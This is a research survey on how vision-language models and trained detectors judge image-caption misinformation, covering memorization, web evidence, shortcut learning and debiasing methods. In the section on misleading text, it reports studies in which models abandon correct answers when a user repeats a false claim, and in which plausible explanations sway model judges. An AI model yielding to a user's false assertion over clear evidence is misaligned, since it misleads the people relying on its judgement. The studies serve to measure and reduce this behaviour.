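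XFacta, a dataset by Xiao and colleagues, tests models on events unlikely to be in their training data. Its 2,400 posts from X date from January 2024 to April 2025, after GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023. The 1,200 true posts come from CNN, Fox News, the *Guardian* and the BBC. BBC journalists or X's Community Notes flagged the 1,200 false ones.

The researchers matched the true and false posts by topic and chose true posts whose images resembled those of the false posts overall. They couldn't match the sources, so a professional style could still be a clue to the label, as in the Weibo data.

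They then tested GPT-4o on XFacta and on samples of three older datasets, with and without evidence from web searches.

| Dataset | No evidence | With evidence | True items, no evidence | False items, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes and Reuters fact-checks | 91.9% | 96.7% | 93.5% | 90.3% |
| NewsCLIPpings | 80.7% | 89.5% | 88.2% | 73.2% |
| VERITE | 80.1% | 91.9% | 78% | 82% |
| XFacta | 70.5% | 89.5% | 51% | 90% |

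Evidence improved accuracy by 19 points on XFacta and by 5 to 12 points on the other datasets. Xiao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can do well on the older datasets through memorization alone.

This is plausible for the Snopes and Reuters claims, since the fact-checks were online well before GPT-4o's training cutoff. It is a poor explanation for NewsCLIPpings, where the captions are balanced, so remembering that an event happened doesn't help.

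The last two columns also complicate the argument, because GPT-4o was as good at catching false posts in XFacta as in the Snopes and Reuters data. Its overall score is low because it called about half of the true posts fake. Without memory or evidence, it seems to have treated unfamiliar news as suspicious. On a smaller set of XFacta posts, Gemini 2.0 Flash was better at recognizing true posts (78.3%) than false ones (65%).

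Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, provide stronger evidence of memorization. Their benchmark has 25,000 fact-checked claims, with and without images or videos, and they add new ones every quarter. Models rate each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (acceptable), and the error is the average squared difference from the correct rating. Always answering 0, for "not enough information", gives an error of at most 1.

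Without web search, every model's error rose after its training cutoff. The average went from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from about 0.3 to over 0.7. The models have different cutoffs, so a general increase in difficulty is a less likely explanation. Error also rose after the cutoff for claims with no image or video.

On claims from early 2026, which were too recent to be in any of the models' training data, web search reduced the error from 0.45 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.70 to 0.35 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.64 to 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 1.21 on acceptable claims and only 0.05 on the rest, so it too tended to reject news that wasn't in its training data.

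Rothermel and colleagues didn't remove the image or the text, so their results show that models use memory but not which input triggers it. The text is the more likely trigger, because Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) found in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* that models recalled facts about half as well when they had to recognize something from an image as when the text named it. A model that relies on memory will therefore often be relying on the names in the caption.

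### When the evidence supports only the caption

Web evidence can also make a model rely too little on the photograph. Xiao and colleagues searched Google for the captions of 240 XFacta posts and gave GPT-4o the resulting text. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 97.5% on true posts but fell from 90.8% to 76.7% on false ones.

Posts with an out-of-context image show why. The search results often confirm that the event in the caption took place, but they contain nothing about where the photograph came from. GPT-4o's accuracy on these posts fell from 93.8% to 77.1%, while its average stated confidence rose from 77 to 84 out of 100. The percentages fit a group of 48 posts, so the drop is eight posts.

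Searching with the photograph instead gave a score of 83.3% on the same posts. This is below the score without evidence, but GPT-4o's high starting score is partly due to its tendency to label posts fake. In GPT-4o's best-performing setup, the model assessed the caption and image search results separately before combining them. It correctly classified 91.7% of the true posts and 90.8% of the false ones.

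### What fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular dataset, so the model can learn shortcuts that predict that dataset's labels. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the models in their study of Fakeddit and MMFakeBench because existing models performed poorly without it. The large models that scored 100% on MMFakeBench from either input alone were presumably fine-tuned too. Traces of how the researchers generated the items could explain a perfect score, while common sense about images and captions is unlikely to.

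Fine-tuned detectors also did badly on XFacta. SNIFFER, which was trained on NewsCLIPpings and scores about 88% there, scored 56.1% on XFacta and detected only 41.1% of the false posts. HAMMER, a detector trained on the manipulated images and text in DGM4, scored 57.2%. GPT-4o scored higher than both when given no evidence.

The drop doesn't prove that SNIFFER had learned a unimodal shortcut. SNIFFER was trained on NewsCLIPpings, which contains no false captions or AI-generated images, two of the three kinds of misinformation in XFacta.

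### Misleading text and a clear image

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested how 11 models respond when text contradicts an image. They used 920 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, keeping only questions that every model had answered correctly. They then added a message arguing for a wrong answer and asked again.

One question is about the position of the highest bird in a picture. The bird is flying, but the message says it is sitting. Some messages only repeat the false answer, while others use an argument, a claim of expertise or an appeal to emotion.

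Average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7% after one message. The table shows the four proprietary models and the most and least accurate of the seven open models.

| Model | Repetition | Argument | Average over all four kinds of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 69.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6% | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.8% | 19.2% | 30.3% |
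| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.3% |

Further messages had less effect. After four rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still at 79.4% and GPT-4o at 66.5%. Larger models in the same family generally held up better.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to examine the image carefully and keep the answer consistent with it. This raised the four proprietary models' average accuracy after one message by 4.4 to 8.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 27.4% to 36.0%, so most of the problem remained.

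These drops probably overstate how often a model would accept a false caption. The misleading text came from the user, and models learn to agree with users. GPT-4o gave in far more often to plain repetition than to an argument about the picture, which looks more like deference than a misreading of it. A misinformation-detection prompt, by contrast, asks the model to question the caption. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped them check the image.

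### AI-made versions of news photographs and captions

In *Drifting Away from Truth* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues started with 4,000 image-caption pairs from NewsCLIPpings and changed them while trying to preserve their meaning. They used GPT-4o to reword captions and an image generator to make new versions of the photographs. Human annotators judged that almost all of a sample of the altered pairs kept their core meaning.

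Rewording the captions made little difference to the verdicts. Replacing the photographs with generated versions had a much larger effect.

| Model | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, generated versions | True pairs recognized, original | True pairs recognized, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% | 72.4% | 89.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 64.4% | 75.6% | 35.7% |
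| Qwen-VL-Plus | 73.7% | 63.7% | 91.1% | 62.7% |

All three models caught slightly more false pairs, so their accuracy fell only because they rejected more true pairs. A model that used only the caption would have given the same verdicts as before.

But the models also received web evidence. A reverse image search is less likely to find a match for a newly generated picture, so changing the image also changed the evidence. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell further when the evidence changed more, which suggests that some of the drop came from the search results.

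The altered pairs may also no longer be true. One caption describes a 27-year-old returning to Afghanistan, and the original photograph shows Prince Harry. If a generated version shows a similar soldier with a different face, the caption no longer fits the person in the picture, and a verdict of "fake" could be reasonable even if the general meaning is the same.

### Written explanations as evidence

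Vision-language models can generate explanations for their verdicts. These usually mention both the image and the caption, but that doesn't show that both inputs determined the verdict.

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a post claiming that New Orleans had removed security barriers for repairs before an attack. GPT-4o received the same image and caption twice, once with the full search results and once with a shortened version. With the full results, it identified road work signs in the image but didn't treat them as confirming the claim, and it labeled the caption questionable. With the shortened results, it described the image in much the same way but labeled it consistent with the caption. Since the image was the same both times, the new verdict must have come from either the change in the search results or random variation between runs.

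Li and colleagues give a similar example with GPT-4o-mini and the Prince Harry caption. With the generated picture, the model's stated reason for flagging a mismatch was that the image showed a military helicopter the caption didn't mention. But the original photograph also showed a helicopter, and the model had accepted that pair after citing search results about Harry's military service. The loss of those search results is a more convincing explanation for the change than the helicopter.

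Asking a second model to assess the explanation may not solve the problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The models received each image and answer with or without an explanation supporting the answer.

On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a simple justification. Their rejection rate for correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. The explanations made the models more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

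Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although explanations swayed Luna on a second dataset. The questions weren't about news, but the result is a reason for caution about studies like that of Li and colleagues, who used a vision-language model to grade explanations.

A swap test is a more direct check. Suppose a model accepts a post about a flood as real and cites the submerged street in the photograph as its reason. We can replace the photograph with one of a dry street, keep the caption and search results the same, and run the model again. If it still accepts the post, the submerged street was not necessary for its verdict, even though its explanation cited it. Swapping in a caption about a different event would similarly test the caption.

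The replacement photograph has to contradict the model's stated reason for its verdict, since a photograph of another flooded street might leave the verdict unchanged even if the model used the image. Researchers should also run the model on the original post several times, so that they don't mistake ordinary variation between its answers for an effect of the new photograph.

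## Why training favours one input, and whether debiasing methods help

Training a detector on images and captions together often leaves one input almost unused. This happens because the first cue the detector learns reduces the training error that would otherwise drive it to learn other useful cues, including whether the image and caption match.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on the training items. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the size of each adjustment depends on the gap between the predicted probability and the correct label:

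error signal = predicted probability of "false" − y,

where y is 1 for a false item and 0 for a true one. An untrained detector that gives every item a probability of 50% gets a signal of size 0.5. Suppose it then picks up the full-stop rule from the four-cell example and becomes 95% confident in each correct label. The signal drops to 0.05, so learning to match captions with photographs now proceeds on a tenth of the original signal.

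The detector might still learn the comparison if training went on long enough. But researchers usually end training when validation accuracy stops improving, and here the full-stop rule already gives 100%.

### How long one input stays ahead

*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) analyses this process mathematically for networks whose layers only multiply and add. These networks are much simpler than real detectors, but their learning can be calculated precisely enough to predict when they start using each input.

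Take a two-layer network that processes the image and the caption in separate branches and adds the results. Its weights start close to zero. Each branch then grows exponentially, at a rate set by the covariance between its input and the label. The branch with the larger covariance becomes useful first, and the network goes through a "unimodal phase" in which it relies on that input alone. The times at which the two branches become useful have the ratio

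t(slow) / t(fast) = 1 + (c(fast) − c(slow)) / r(slow).

Here c is the size of an input's covariance with the label, and r(slow) is the slower input's covariance with the error left after the network has learned the faster one. The phase is long if c is much larger for the faster input than for the slower one, or if r(slow) is small.

For example, suppose each input is a single number with a variance of 1, and the covariance with the label is 0.8 for the caption and 0.4 for the image. If the two inputs are uncorrelated, r is 0.4 and the ratio is 1 + 0.4/0.4 = 2, so the image takes twice as long to learn as the caption. If their correlation is 0.4, r falls to 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the image takes six times as long. At a correlation of 0.5, r is zero and the network never learns to use the image. This doesn't make its predictions worse, because the image adds no linear information to the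 caption.

Covariance also depends on the scale of the input. Doubling all the numbers that represent the image doubles its covariance with the label without making it more informative. A network can therefore start with the input that is faster to learn even when the other would reduce the error more.

The phase in which a network learns from only one input lasts longer the deeper in the network the two inputs meet. A linear network that joins them in its first layer learns from both at once. Many misinformation detectors have separate encoders and join the inputs late, which should make the problem worse. The VERITE team's concatenation version is closer to joining them in the first layer, because its encoders are frozen and the trained layers receive both vectors together.

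A delay in learning the slower input becomes permanent if the network can fit all the training items from the faster one. It can do this when it has more adjustable weights than the data can determine, as large networks usually do. It can then memorize whatever the useful cues don't explain, until no error remains for the slower input to reduce. VMU-Twitter may be easy to memorize because it has few images and often repeats them.

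The theory describes how two separate cues compete, but it doesn't cover how a cue competes with a comparison of the image and caption, which is the case that matters most for out-of-context pairs. A linear network can't represent whether the two match, because its output is an image score plus a caption score, however many layers it has. In the balanced four-cell example, both covariances with the label are zero, so neither branch would learn anything. The shrinking error signal applies to both kinds of competition, though, and a comparison is probably slower to learn than a punctuation mark.

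### A color cue that fails at test time

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, tested what happens when a cue that a network learns quickly becomes unreliable. They gave a network two pictures of the same handwritten digit, one gray and one colored. The color nearly always indicated the digit in the training data but was only weakly related to it in the test data.

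They ran the same comparison on two datasets without a planted cue. ModelNet40 has front and rear views of objects, and NVGesture has hand gestures recorded by a color camera and a depth sensor. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | Digits with the color cue | ModelNet40 | NVGesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single input | 99.1% | 89.3% | 77.6% |
| Both inputs, ordinary training | 45.3% | 90.1% | 79.8% |
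| Both inputs, RUBi | 44.8% | 90.5% | 80.0% |
| Both inputs, rebalanced training | 91.0% | 91.4% | 80.2% |

The ordinary network got more than half of the test items wrong, even though its input included the gray digit and a model given only that digit scored 99.1%. On the other two datasets, where the training cues still worked at test time, the scores barely showed the problem.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much each branch of a network gained from the other's input. In one gesture model, the depth recording accounted for 63% of the colour branch's accuracy, while colour accounted for only 1% of the depth branch's. When they fed a network two copies of the same input, neither copy had an advantage on average over many training runs. With two different inputs, training tended to favour a particular one, which fits the idea that networks come to rely on whichever input is faster to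 learn.

Their remedy, in the last row, tracks how quickly the network is learning from each input. When learning from one input gets too far ahead, the next few training steps block information from passing into the other input's branch, so that branch has to learn from its own input.

RUBi, in the third row, is a debiasing method from research on visual question answering. It trains an extra branch on one input and uses that branch's predictions to reduce the weight of training items that are easy to answer from that input alone. It made no difference to the color problem. Its scores on the two ordinary datasets were slightly higher than with standard training, so tests on those datasets alone would have suggested that it helped a little.

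The rebalanced network still scores eight points lower than prediction from the gray digit alone, because it averages the outputs of its two branches and the color branch is often wrong. The gray picture is also enough to solve the task, so the network can learn to use both inputs more evenly without learning to check whether they belong together.

Learning speed may not be the only reason training favours one input. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the loss of an input partly to neurons in the fusion layers that respond to several unrelated features at once, which entangles features from the two inputs. It also cites a general tendency of networks to settle on simple solutions. Entanglement could help explain why adding captions seemed to lower accuracy on VMU-Twitter.

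### How much of the bias comes from the data

Papadopoulos and colleagues describe unimodal bias as "not (entirely) algorithmic" because single-input detectors outperformed multimodal ones on VMU-Twitter and COSMOS but not on held-out items from the training datasets.

The held-out results are weak evidence because those items contain the same shortcuts as the training items, so relying on captions does not lower a detector's score. On the full CHASMA dataset, for example, a detector using captions alone scored 90.1%, and the attention version with both inputs scored 91.3%. The second detector could still be making very little use of the photograph.

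Their other results are better evidence that training can settle on a shortcut only if the dataset contains one. The same Transformer learned to relate image and caption when trained on random mismatches, so its architecture doesn't prevent this. On COSMOS, caption-only detectors beat those with both inputs after training on replaced names or on false captions written by people, but not after training on mismatched but truthful captions.

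The architecture still makes a difference. With the same encoder and the same CHASMA-D training data, the concatenation version did about five points better on COSMOS than the attention version. Both the training method and the training data are therefore reasonable places to look for remedies.

### What a successful debiasing method should do to the scores

A detector that relies on the full-stop rule scores 100% on pairs with the cue and, as shown earlier, 50% once someone restores the missing full stops. If a debiasing method makes it compare image and caption instead, and it does so correctly 80% of the time, its score falls from 100% to 80% on the original test and rises from 50% to 80% on the corrected one.

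Debiasing methods therefore need to be tested on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, either because the data are balanced or because they come from another source. Neither a drop nor a gain on the biased test shows whether a method works. On Weibo, for example, a method could gain a point by recognizing newsroom style more accurately. The evidence for RETSIMD, which illustrates a post's text with generated pictures, has this problem because its gains are all on GossipCop, Weibo and Twitter.

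### Subtracting the effect of the image

*Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tries to remove two biases. The first is a "psycholinguistic" bias in the text, meaning wording that accompanies fake news without making it false. The second is inferring the label from the image alone. To correct the second, the method estimates what the detector would predict from only the image, then subtracts this from the detector's actual prediction.

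The calculation uses the kind of direct effect that Lin and colleagues measured to label benchmark items. For an image I and a caption C, with blanks standing in for missing inputs:

total effect = score(I, C) − score(blank, blank)
direct effect of the image = score(I, blank) − score(blank, blank)
corrected score = total effect − β × direct effect of the image.

With β = 1, the formula removes the whole direct effect. *Mitigating Modality Bias in Multi-modal Entity Alignment from a Causal Perspective* (2025) uses an adjustable β for a different task, matching entries that describe the same thing in two databases.

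Suppose a detector labels a post fake if its score is above zero. A post with a blank image and a blank caption scores zero.

| Post | Score with both | Score from image alone | Corrected, β = 1 | Corrected, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph that looks edited, true caption | +1.3 | +2.0 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Doctored photograph, caption repeating what it shows | +2.2 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

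Without a correction, the detector wrongly flags the first post because of how the photograph looks. Full subtraction fixes this but makes the detector miss the doctored photograph in the second post, because the method can't distinguish an image shortcut from real evidence in the image. The detector gets both posts right with a β of 0.75, but would get the first wrong below 0.65 and the second wrong above 0.88.

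Someone has to choose β, and the choice depends on the data they use. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025), which applies subtraction to large vision-language models, sets the weights by searching for the best F1 on a validation set. It corrects for both inputs:

corrected probabilities = p(both) − α × p(image only) − β × p(text only).

If the validation captions contain the full-stop cue, the uncorrected detector already has a perfect F1, so no correction can score higher than α = β = 0. The search can find a useful correction only if the validation data lack the shortcut, and such data would also be good for training.

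Removing the image's direct effect also doesn't make a detector compare the image with the caption. If a detector only adds an image score to a caption score, fully subtracting the image's effect leaves a caption-only detector. Subtracting both direct effects from the raw scores would leave only the interaction between image and caption, which is roughly what Hessel and Lee's EMAP removes. For an additive detector, that remainder is zero for every post.

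Chen and colleagues report that their framework improves detection on two real-world benchmark datasets. These improvements can't show whether the subtraction removed a shortcut or produced a better-tuned classifier. VERITE would be a suitable test, since a detector that uses only the image can't score above 66.2% on it.

### Averaging over styles of wording

Later causal methods intervene during training instead of correcting the final score. *Deconfounded Reasoning for Multimodal Fake News Detection via Causal Intervention* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses three "confounders": emotive or pseudo-logical wording, visual style such as filters, and misleading combinations of sound and picture.

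For wording, they use a standard technique called backdoor adjustment. An ordinary classifier judges a post together with the wording it happens to have. The adjusted one averages over all styles of wording c, weighted by how common each style is in the dataset:

adjusted probability of "fake" = Σ over c of P(fake | post, c) × P(c).

Suppose an ordinary classifier gives a claim a 90% chance of being labeled fake when the wording is emotive and 30% when it is plain, and 40% of posts are emotive. The adjusted probability averages these two figures, weighted by how common each wording is: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%. Both versions of the claim get this probability, so the tone no longer affects the verdict.

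The implementation departs from this formula. Liu and colleagues count how many words in each post fall into 20 categories typical of fake news, then use those counts to weight the representation of wording that they add to the post. The result still depends on the post's own wording, a dependence the average was supposed to remove. Some of the benefit could come from giving the classifier a ready-made list of suspicious words.

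They report accuracy gains over earlier systems of 4.27% on FakeSV and 4.80% on FVC. Both datasets contain videos with titles, sound and comments, so the results are weak evidence about image-caption pairs. The results also don't show whether the detector ignores loaded wording or makes better use of it. Rewriting the test posts in a neutral tone, while keeping their claims, would show which.

### Harder false pairs for training

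Training data without shortcuts would leave less bias to correct afterwards. Papadopoulos and colleagues designed CHASMA ("crossmodal hard synthetic misalignment") to make false image-caption pairs for training, using captions that were written by people and fit the photograph's subject.

The method starts with a true pair from VisualNews, a large collection of news photographs and captions, and replaces the caption with one of some 400,000 misleading captions from Fakeddit. CLIP picks the misleading caption most similar to either the true caption or the photograph, with an equal chance of each. One resulting pair attaches a joke about a demonstration, originally posted with a drawing, to a photograph of a real protest.

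Many captions recur because the search returned only 145,891 different ones for more than a million photographs. CHASMA-D keeps each caption only once. In a sample of 100 false pairs, the researchers judged 73% to be misinformation that involves both inputs, compared with about 14% in Fakeddit. Another 12% were asymmetric, 9% were unclear and 6% were accidentally true, such as a picture of firefighters captioned "Firemen battling a blaze".

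They then tested the data on VERITE, a benchmark designed to counter unimodal bias. Few other remedies have results on such a benchmark. Adding CHASMA-D to training pairs with swapped names raised the attention version's accuracy from 47.7% to 52.1%, the best result among four combinations of CHASMA data and swapped names. All four improved on 47.7%, by 2.9 points on average.

The breakdown shows where the gain came from.

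| Accuracy on VERITE | Swapped names only | With CHASMA-D added |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs, all pairs | 47.7% | 52.1% |
| True pairs | 64.5% | 70.7% |
| Out-of-context pairs | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Miscaptioned images | 35.2% | 33.4% |
| Caption only, all pairs | 33.1% | 43.7% |

CHASMA-D supplies examples of miscaptioned images, but that was the only class on which accuracy didn't improve. The caption-only detector gained 10.6 points, more than twice as much as the detector with both inputs. Detectors evidently learned something about false captions from the new data that carries over to VERITE, but not how to check a caption against a photograph.

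A detector trained on CHASMA is likely to rely on the caption, because the true captions come from newsrooms and the false ones from Reddit. The style of a caption therefore gives away most labels, however well the photograph fits. Better matching makes the photograph relevant, but the detector can still predict most labels without it. The same team's later data, with false captions written by a vision-language model, raised the best VERITE score to 54.2%, again with no clear sign that the photograph helps with miscaptioned images.

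Balancing the captions in the training data, as NewsCLIPpings does, would remove the style cue. But as with test sets, this isn't possible for captions about events that never happened.

### Training with parts of the input missing

Another approach removes parts of the input during training so that a detector can't depend on any one of them. In *Towards Robust and Realible Multimodal Misinformation Recognition with Incomplete Modality*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) delete some of each post's words and mask some of the squares in its image. Their system, MMLNet, makes one prediction from the text, one from the image and one from both, then combines the three using learned weights. Training also makes the system's representations of posts more similar when the posts share a label and less similar when they don't.

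With complete posts, MMLNet scored 95.2% on Weibo, compared with 92.5% for the best earlier system in the comparison. When three quarters of one input and a quarter of the other were missing, it scored 92.6% or 90.2%, depending on which input lost more. The results table and the discussion contradict each other about which score belongs to which case, so these figures can't show whether MMLNet relies more on text or on images.

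Zhou and colleagues used the same rates of missing content in training and testing, and kept each post's original label. They tested MMLNet on two versions of the Weibo dataset and on Pheme, a collection of tweets about five news events. Pheme is the most demanding of the three because they trained on three events and tested on the others, so the model couldn't use an event's name to predict the label. MMLNet scored 87.8% there, about two points above the best earlier system, which is evidence that it generalizes to new events. However, none of these datasets balances the captions or images.

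Keeping a detector accurate when the image or caption is missing conflicts with removing unimodal bias. A detector can predict a post's original label from one half of the post only if that half predicts the label. On a balanced test, where neither half alone predicts the label, no method can do this better than chance. Training a detector to stay accurate without the image rewards it for using anything in the text that predicts the label, including shortcuts.

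Keeping the original label is a problem for out-of-context pairs, as it was in the removal tests. *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* avoids this by scoring a detector on whether the remaining content is real. Its method, HMDR, fine-tunes the vision-language model Qwen3.5-4B on complete posts only. It works on the model's attention heads, the parallel units that determine which words and image regions influence each other.

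HMDR first sorts the heads by whether they attend more to the text, to the image or to both. It then weakens groups that receive too much attention and strengthens the rest, using the factor

1 + 1/3 − the group's share of attention.

A group with 60% of the attention gets a factor of 0.73, and one with 10% gets 1.23, before a final rescaling. The method also swaps in an image from another post and trains the text representation to stay the same. Likewise, it swaps in text from another post and trains the image representation to stay the same. The heads that attend to both inputs are exempt, so the model can still learn how image and text relate.

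The method's results fit the pattern expected of real debiasing in one respect. On complete posts from FineFake, adding the swapping step lowered macro-F1 from 83.1% to 81.7%, but it raised the average score on posts with one input missing from 61.5% to 67.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small drop could be noise.

The gains on isolated photographs are less convincing. HMDR recognized 65.4% of the genuine photographs from misleading combinations in FineFake, compared with 24.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but it recognized only 40.8% of the fabricated images, down from 71.5%. Based on the published counts, the average of the recall rates for genuine and fabricated images is 61.3% for both models. HMDR appears to have become more likely to label a photograph real without getting better at telling real from fake. For text, the same average improves from about 72% to 77%.

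HMDR's test is stricter than MMLNet's because it gives a detector no credit for calling just the image or the caption of a misleading pair fake. It still doesn't show whether the detector compares the two when it has both.

### Planting a shortcut and taking it away

A version of the color experiment would test any of these methods on image-caption pairs. Researchers could take NewsCLIPpings, whose captions are balanced, and remove the final full stop from the captions of nearly all the false pairs in the training data. They would then train one copy of the same detector on the original pairs, one on the altered pairs, and one on the altered pairs with the debiasing method, and test all three on the original test set.

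The first detector shows how well a model can perform without the shortcut, and the second shows how much the shortcut lowers performance. A debiasing method that works should recover most of the difference. For a fair test, the researchers would have to choose settings such as β on altered validation pairs, because someone with a real dataset doesn't know which shortcuts it contains.

Khatiwada's dataset could be used to test debiasing on a shortcut that nobody planted, the punctuation in its captions. A debiased detector trained on the original Nepali and English captions should lose less accuracy than an ordinary one when tested on captions without punctuation. With 228 test pairs, the experiment could detect only a large effect, but the punctuation cue is strong enough to produce one.
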